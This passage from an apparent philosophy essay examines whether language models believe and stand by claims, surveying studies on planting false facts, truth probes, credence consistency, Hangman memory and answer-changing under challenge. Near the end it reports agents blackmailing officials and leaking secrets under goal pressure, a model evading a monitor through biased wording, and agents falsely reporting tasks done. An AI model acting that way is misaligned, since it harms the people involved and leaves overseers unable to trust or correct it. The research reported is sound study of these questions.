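None of this shows whether the model feels that the claim is true, and it is little evidence of whether the model formed the belief itself. The researchers chose what the model read, and it had no chance to compare their documents with other evidence. But a person who grows up surrounded by propaganda may be in a similar position, and she still believes what she has absorbed.

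### Relying on a claim without believing it

The prompted models relied on the false claim when they wrote oven software for 450°F and adjusted their estimates to match, but they dropped it when someone told them to think again. This looks like what Cohen called acceptance. A prompted model seems to use the claim as a premise for one conversation without changing what it learned in training, much as the juror relies on the defendant's innocence only in the jury room.

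The comparison is inexact because Cohen's juror chooses her policy and the model did not choose its own. There is also a simpler explanation for why the prompted models dropped the claim. They were trained to follow instructions, so they may have used the claim because of one instruction and dropped it because of a later one. But the document-trained models got the same later instruction and mostly kept the claim. So whatever made the prompted models drop it, the two methods left the claim with a different status in the system.

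Slocum and colleagues found that a truth probe did not detect that difference. They trained an ordinary probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and then applied it to the planted claims. For all but the most blatant claims, it classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. It did so both after prompting, when the model would soon abandon the claim, and after document training, when the model would defend it. The probe may be detecting something closer to "true as far as this conversation goes" than to "true". If so, even an accurate and coherent probe can fail to distinguish acceptance from belief.

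In a more demanding test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts it already knew, and looked for any single direction in its activity that separated the false ones from the rest. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes picked out most of the false claims but could not detect the most plausible ones planted by document training, which were all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This method found no difference between how the network represents those claims and how it represents what it learned in the ordinary way.

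Where the probes did find a difference, they may not have found the network's version of the planner's hypothesis store. When the researchers analysed one of the probes, they found that it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, but also on features that respond to how normal a text seems. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe was picking up on this difference in wording. They point out that a network can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it, just as a person may remember reading something in an odd newspaper and still believe it.

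### A place in the prompt for facts

Document training requires a separate round of training for each new fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to build one model that would believe any fact placed between two special markers in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on invented documents about many false facts, and before each document they put the fact it was about between the markers. Then they gave the model false facts that had not appeared in its training.

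A response counted as a success only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the instructions as its source. A response that begins "The provided facts state that…" treats the fact as someone else's premise. In one test, the untrained model went along with the fact in 30 per cent of its responses, but did so without saying where the fact came from in only 8 per cent. On simple questions, training on 100 facts raised the success rate from 9 per cent to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent. When a user pushed back, however, the trained model gave up its facts more often than models that had each been trained on a single fact.

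Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the fact without citing its source. The success rate rose again, but this is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because a sign of belief is not much use as evidence once a system has been trained to show it. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may simply have learned not to mention the markers, without believing the fact any more than before.

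They therefore also examined the model's internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it would tend to make the model say. The researchers counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while a model processed text that took the planted fact for granted. If a model would not write such text itself, they had it read text by a model that would. In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the markers enclosed a false fact than when they enclosed no fact. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts.

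The trained model processed the same false statements differently depending on their position. The lens found more signs of falsity when the statements were in the instructions but outside the markers than when they were between the markers. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the planner with two stores. It suggests that a language model can learn to give a sentence a status separate from its meaning, which is what functionalists say assent consists in.

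But a model may not register a claim as false and still not believe it, just as a reader absorbed in a novel doesn't think "false" at every sentence yet doesn't believe the story. The lens and the probes also seem to give conflicting results for ordinary prompting. Slocum's probe classified prompted claims as true, while the lens results suggested that an untrained model registers them as false. These findings may be compatible, because the two groups used different models and prompts, and Slocum's prompts were chosen to be persuasive. Even so, nobody has yet identified an internal feature that reliably separates the claims a model believes from those it is only going along with.

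### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single degree of belief could explain many different answers, without looking inside the network. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model read a patient's details and had to judge whether she had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and had to judge whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and had to predict which of two groups would score higher.

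For each case they put 16 separate questions to the model. Three asked how likely the thing was, as a number, as a range or on a verbal scale. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Most of the decisions came in matched sets that differ in wording but ought to get the same answer. If the unknown were whether a bridge is closed, one set would be:

- Take the detour if the chance that the bridge is closed is above one third.
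- Take the detour if missing a closure is twice as bad as a needless detour.
- Accept a bet that wins two points if the bridge is closed and loses one if it is open.

Someone with credence *p* in a closure should expect to gain 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points from the bet, which is positive only when *p* is above one third. The second wording gives the same threshold.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind all 16 answers there was a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, for how strongly the model believed that the answer was yes. For a decision, they assumed that

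logit P(act) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). The formula means that a higher *z* always makes the model more likely to act, and that there is some value of *z* at which it is equally likely to act or not. The number β determines how sharp the change is. With a threshold of one third and β = 5, for example, the model would act about 3 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2 and about 97 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.5.

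For new cases, they estimated *z* from a model's three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The results for weak models were much worse. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

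Strong and weak models also differed in the matched sets. The wording changed how strongly Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had to believe something before it would act, and models like it were often more reluctant when the decision was described as a bet. Such effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the models that Smolin and Wilder examined in this way. The strong models could also say what they believed. For the best of them, the answer to one plain question about the probability achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers together.

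Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs to these models helps predict what they do. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist will take the results as evidence of belief, since she thinks that a system has beliefs if attributing them successfully predicts its behaviour. But she would want such predictions to succeed for more than one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question.

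Even a very simple system can be coherent in this way. A clinic could write a formula that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure and compared it with a threshold. A single number would predict all the formula's decisions, but that would be a bad reason to say that the formula had beliefs. The case for the language models is stronger, because nobody wrote a formula for them and the same pattern held in three unrelated domains. For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder could fit their equations in two domains and make accurate predictions in the third, for a kind of wording they had left out when fitting them.

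The number *z* is also a credence, and people can act sensibly on a credence without having the corresponding belief. The study shows that capable models act on something like a degree of confidence, but not that they ever treat a question as settled and stop looking for evidence, as the planner does when it moves a sentence to its premise store. The study also could not detect a feeling of conviction, since a system without one could give all 16 answers.

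One part of the study bears on whether the network or the instance holds the belief, and a little on authorship. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the passages. Instances with the same network and the same facts ended up with different degrees of belief because they had reasoned differently. They still had much in common, since the answers after one passage usually helped to predict those after another. It seems reasonable to attribute what they shared to the network and the rest to the instance.

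So a model's conclusion depends partly on the reasoning it has just produced. Boghossian's taking condition also requires the model to draw its conclusion because it takes its reasons to support that conclusion. One could test for this by showing the model that a step in its reasoning was mistaken and checking whether the probability it gives its conclusion changes in the right direction and by the right amount. Smolin and Wilder only compared passages of reasoning that the models had produced themselves, so they could not tell whether a model would withdraw a conclusion when its reasons turned out to be mistaken.

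## Whether language models stand by what they say

A model's stated probability can depend on the reasoning it has just written, and may change in its next reply. But when the driver tells her neighbour that the bridge is closed, he expects her to say the same thing ten minutes later unless she has learned something new, to explain herself if he doubts her, and to turn off before the river when she drives that way herself. Researchers can look for such conduct in a language model without first settling whether the model believes anything. Their findings may be evidence of persistence, of being bound or of caring.

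### Keeping an unspoken choice

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot in the first player's position never settles on an object, but makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones. Many chat programs let the user regenerate the latest reply, which can reveal this. Suppose the user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot says it was a lighthouse. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may say it was a windmill, which fits all the earlier answers equally well, whereas a player who had chosen the lighthouse at the start would name it again.

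People can play this way too. The physicist John Wheeler described a "surprise version" of the game, in which the other guests at a party secretly agree not to choose an object, and each answers as he likes as long as some object still fits all the answers. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the chatbot test into a classroom exercise, compares the chatbot to Wheeler's guests. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that anyone has chosen an object. The test can show that a chatbot hasn't chosen one only because the user can replay the end of the game, which isn't possible at a party.

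In *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that claim to have chosen a number have actually chosen one. They gave 17 models a conversation in which a user asks the assistant to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the assistant replies that it has. For each of the ten numbers, they then asked in 200 separate copies of the conversation whether it was the chosen one. If a player chooses a number and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1, even if the player has favourites. Seven of the models never said "yes" to any number, and for five more the total was about 0.2 or less. Each "no" is a sensible guess, since any one number is probably wrong, but together they imply that the assistant was not thinking of a number.

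Two models had totals close to 1, but this is weak evidence that they had chosen a number. One of them, a version of GPT-4o, had a total of 1.09 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers wrote the assistant's claim to have thought of a number, so no model could choose one before the question arrived. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They did no better than the others, but they had no chance to write down a number beforehand.

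In another of the group's experiments, models had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o got through 27 of 200 games without contradicting itself, and a smaller version got through none. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models having no object in mind. But when they named an object for GPT-4o in every question, it still contradicted itself in 158 games, compared with 173 when it had to imagine one. Not having an object in mind therefore cannot explain most of the contradictions.

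### Whether a private note is a commitment

Shanahan and colleagues remarked in a footnote that the problem is easy to fix, because the system could record its object in a monologue hidden from the user. Reasoning models already write something like this monologue, but ordinary chat programs discard it after each reply, so a word the model chose there is gone by the next turn.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a system without private notes cannot play games like Hangman properly. Suppose the system is hosting a game and has revealed that the secret word has five letters and ends in RRY. The word could be "ferry" or "lorry", and the player guesses E. The correct reply depends on the word, but a system that has only the visible conversation has the same information in either case. It will therefore give each possible reply the same probability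 in both cases, and cannot be sure of being right in both.

The proof shows only that a system that remembers nothing cannot keep to a choice that might have gone differently after the same opening, which is the kind of choice a host is supposed to make. A system that always chose "ferry" could still play perfectly without memory, because it could work out the same word again at every turn.

To test real models, the researchers had each one play Hangman and a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret. In the others they asked about five candidates that all fitted the game so far, including the secret the model had just revealed. A model passed if it said "yes" to that candidate and "no" to the rest, and had not already given the secret away. The table gives the percentage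 of 50 games that each model passed.

| Model | Hangman, no notes | Hangman, private reasoning kept | Patient, no notes | Patient, private reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

So models that reason in private do much better if they can keep what they wrote, though they don't need to keep all of it. In another arrangement, each model kept a short note, usually under 100 tokens, and rewrote it every turn. With these notes, the four models passed between 76 and 100 per cent of the Hangman games.

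People also use notes to commit themselves, so a model's reliance on a note does not by itself show that it is unable to make a commitment. When a chess game stops for the night, the player whose turn it is may write down her next move and seal it in an envelope, which the arbiter keeps. She is bound to the move because she cannot alter it and other people will open the envelope. The models' notes did not bind them in this way, because a model could have written a new word at any turn without anyone else knowing. It kept the old word because it still treated the note as having settled the question, much as the planner treats a sentence in its premise store.

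The note therefore substitutes for memory, and whether there is also a commitment depends on how the system uses it. Qwen3 32B kept all its reasoning when it played the patient, but still passed only 16 per cent of the games. Without notes, it tended to reveal the diagnosis, and writing something down does not prevent this. A model that keeps to its note shows persistence, but it is not answerable to anyone for its choice because it has not yet told anyone what it chose.

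### Holding an answer under challenge

A language model's earlier answers stay in the conversation, so it needs no private memory to stand by them. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested whether ten models did so. The models answered questions on subjects such as science, law and logical fallacies, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Over 67,640 conversations, the models on average changed 46 per cent of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy.

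The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Models changed 27 per cent of their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 57 per cent when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?" They changed 47 per cent when the user disagreed and claimed a doctorate in linguistics, which has little bearing on a question about science. But every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they were not simply deferring to the user. GPT-4 changed 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones.

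People question wrong answers more often than right ones, so it is reasonable to give a challenge some weight. In this experiment a challenge was not evidence of a mistake, because the user questioned every answer, but a single conversation could not reveal that. The models may therefore have given up some answers because of a habit that works better with real users. That hardly justifies how often Claude 1.3 yielded. It gave up 60 per cent of its right answers and lost 35 points of accuracy.

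Laban and colleagues contrast the models with human test-takers, who usually gain marks by changing answers on reflection. In one study they cite, 99 per cent of dental students did. But those students reconsidered on their own, so we can't tell from this contrast how well people would have stood up to being told they were wrong.

### Clinging and overreacting

Other experiments have found models too reluctant to change their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two figures was a city's latitude. They then told it how a second, fictitious model had answered and how often that model was right. In half the conditions, Gemma could see its first answer. In the others, the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". They could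 not have done this with people, who would remember what they had said.

Gemma changed its answer in 13 per cent of cases when its original answer was visible and in 33 per cent when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39 and 85 per cent. The visible answer added no new information about the city, but it still made the model more confident. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

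In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected about three-quarters of these planted errors, so it was not just copying what it saw.

The same model overreacted to disagreement. Suppose the driver is 80 per cent sure that the bridge is closed, and an acquaintance who is right 70 per cent of the time tells her that it is open. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in a closure should become:

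(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The driver should lose some confidence but still think the bridge is probably closed. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence, on average, about 2.6 times as far as it should have under the theorem. If the driver overreacted that much, her confidence would fall below 0.4 and she would change her mind. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

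One adviser was right exactly half the time. With two possible answers, that is no better than a coin flip, so its advice should not affect anyone's confidence. The oddest result is that Gemma was still more likely than not to switch to the adviser's answer when its own answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below 0.77.

GPT-4o showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep an answer when it could see it, but the researchers couldn't access the numbers they needed to measure its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues have since published a version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

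People stick to their answers too. In one experiment that Kumaran and colleagues discuss, people decided which way a field of dots was moving, and their later estimates of the exact direction were biased towards that decision. People also tend to seek evidence that supports their choices. Gemma's tendency to give contrary advice too much weight is less familiar, and the researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential.

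### Changing an answer for a reason

Models may sometimes yield simply because their reply is cut off after they apologise but before they reconsider. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them write a reply of limited length before giving a final answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the small model Qwen3-4B gave up 39 per cent of its right answers when the limit cut its reply short, but only 12 per cent when it finished the reply. Harder questions may produce longer replies, so the interruption may not explain the whole difference.

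An apology also doesn't reliably show that a model has changed its answer, since models, like people, can apologise and still disagree. *Room to Reconsider* separately counts replies that open with a concession such as "You're right" but keep the correct answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which examines 14 models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, records whether a model apologises or pushes back separately from whether it yields to the user.

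A model that rarely changes its answers is not necessarily committed to them. A recorded announcement that a bridge is closed stays the same when people object, but it can't answer their objections, and it stays the same even after the bridge reopens. Someone who is bound by a claim has to defend it or take it back, depending on the objection. Suppose a driver tells her neighbour that the bridge is closed. If he only asks whether she is sure, she can tell him that she heard it on the radio. If he has just driven over the bridge, she should withdraw the claim. A model that always keeps its answer, or always changes it, will get one of these cases wrong.

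A test of commitment in this sense must therefore vary the reasons as well as the pressure. *Who Flips?* (2026) partly does this. Seven leading models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a multi-subject exam. When a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it a coherent argument for a wrong option, written by that model or another. This separates yielding to an argument from yielding to mere disagreement. But a model that changes its answer has not necessarily failed, since a careful person may also give up a true belief when she can find no fault in an argument against it.

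We could test this by giving the model two arguments for the same wrong option, one with a subtle mistake and one with an obvious mistake. If the model switched to the wrong option equally often after both, the quality of the arguments would not explain the switch. Gemma passed a rough version of this test. It changed its answer more often when the researchers described the adviser as more accurate, and less often when its own initial confidence was higher. Both factors should affect its answer, though Gemma did not give them the right weight.

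### Acting as one has said one will

The driver's neighbour would also be puzzled if she told him the bridge was closed and then started driving across it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) provides the nearest comparison between language models and people. It gave ten models and 47 people a questionnaire about their values, then asked them to make decisions in particular situations. In both groups, the values they declared matched the values behind their decisions only weakly.

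By this measure, people are not clearly better than models at acting on the values they profess. But a weak match between professed values and decisions does not necessarily mean that someone has broken a commitment. A person who values both honesty and kindness will sometimes have to put one before the other, and ticking a box to endorse a value is not a promise to act on it. The decisions were also only answers to questions, and nobody had to carry them out.

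People also varied widely in both parts of the study, while the models gave very similar answers, with correlations between models of 0.85 to 1 on the questionnaire and close to 1 on the decisions. This suggests the models' choices reflect similarities in their training more than positions each reached for itself, although people also absorb many of their values from those around them.

Language models behave worse in some experiments that let them act than in tests that only ask them questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study by Lynch and colleagues in which models worked as agents with harmless business goals and then came under pressure, for example because the company changed direction. Some models from every developer in the study resorted to conduct such as blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material to competitors. The same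 models score well on ordinary tests of safety and judgment, so their answers in those tests evidently did not determine what they would do when their goals conflicted with the company's.

Smith and colleagues give reasons for caution about calling this hypocrisy. A model in an invented scenario may be playing the part the scenario seems to call for, and it may have no plan to mislead anyone. They compare the model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

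Smith and colleagues give an example from machine learning, a model that summarised loan applications for another model to decide on. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a scheme to get past the monitor or a mere reflex, and Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely in such a narrow task. Bernard Williams held that a believer must be able to choose to be insincere. To show that a model can do this, researchers would have to change what it has reason to think its audience knows and see whether its false statements change accordingly.

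A more ordinary problem is that agents sometimes report work as finished when it is not. The survey also describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer system showed that it had not. If the planner told a dispatcher that it had warned the hospital, he would rely on its word and stop trying to reach the hospital himself. If the report were false, the harm would be the same whether the planner was lying or had lost track of what it had done.

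Promises are the clearest case, because they state in advance what the speaker will do. In the simulated workplace described earlier, models sometimes dropped promises that nobody had tried to cancel. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites other studies in which agents agree to follow a procedure and then break it. The paper itself is about promises that an agent already cannot keep when it makes them, because it will not be running when the time comes. For example, a chatbot might tell the driver that it will let her know when the bridge reopens, although nothing in the system will start it again unless she writes to it.

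Such a chatbot has told her that she can count on something when she cannot. This is not a failure of persistence in the usual sense, because the chatbot's purpose has not weakened and it need not have changed its mind. People who made this promise would be at fault if they knew, or should have known, that they could not keep it. To avoid the fault, a chatbot would need accurate information about what it can do after the conversation ends. Its developers are better placed than it is to provide that information or to add a timer that wakes it up.

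None of these experiments tests whether a model cares about being right. A model that resorts to blackmail in relentless pursuit of a goal may still not care whether anything it says is true. A more relevant experiment would vary how much harm a wrong answer could do. The driver might ask for directions once for an outing and once with a patient in the back seat. If the chatbot rechecked the traffic camera only the second time, without being told to, it would at least be treating a mistake about the bridge as worse when someone could die from it.
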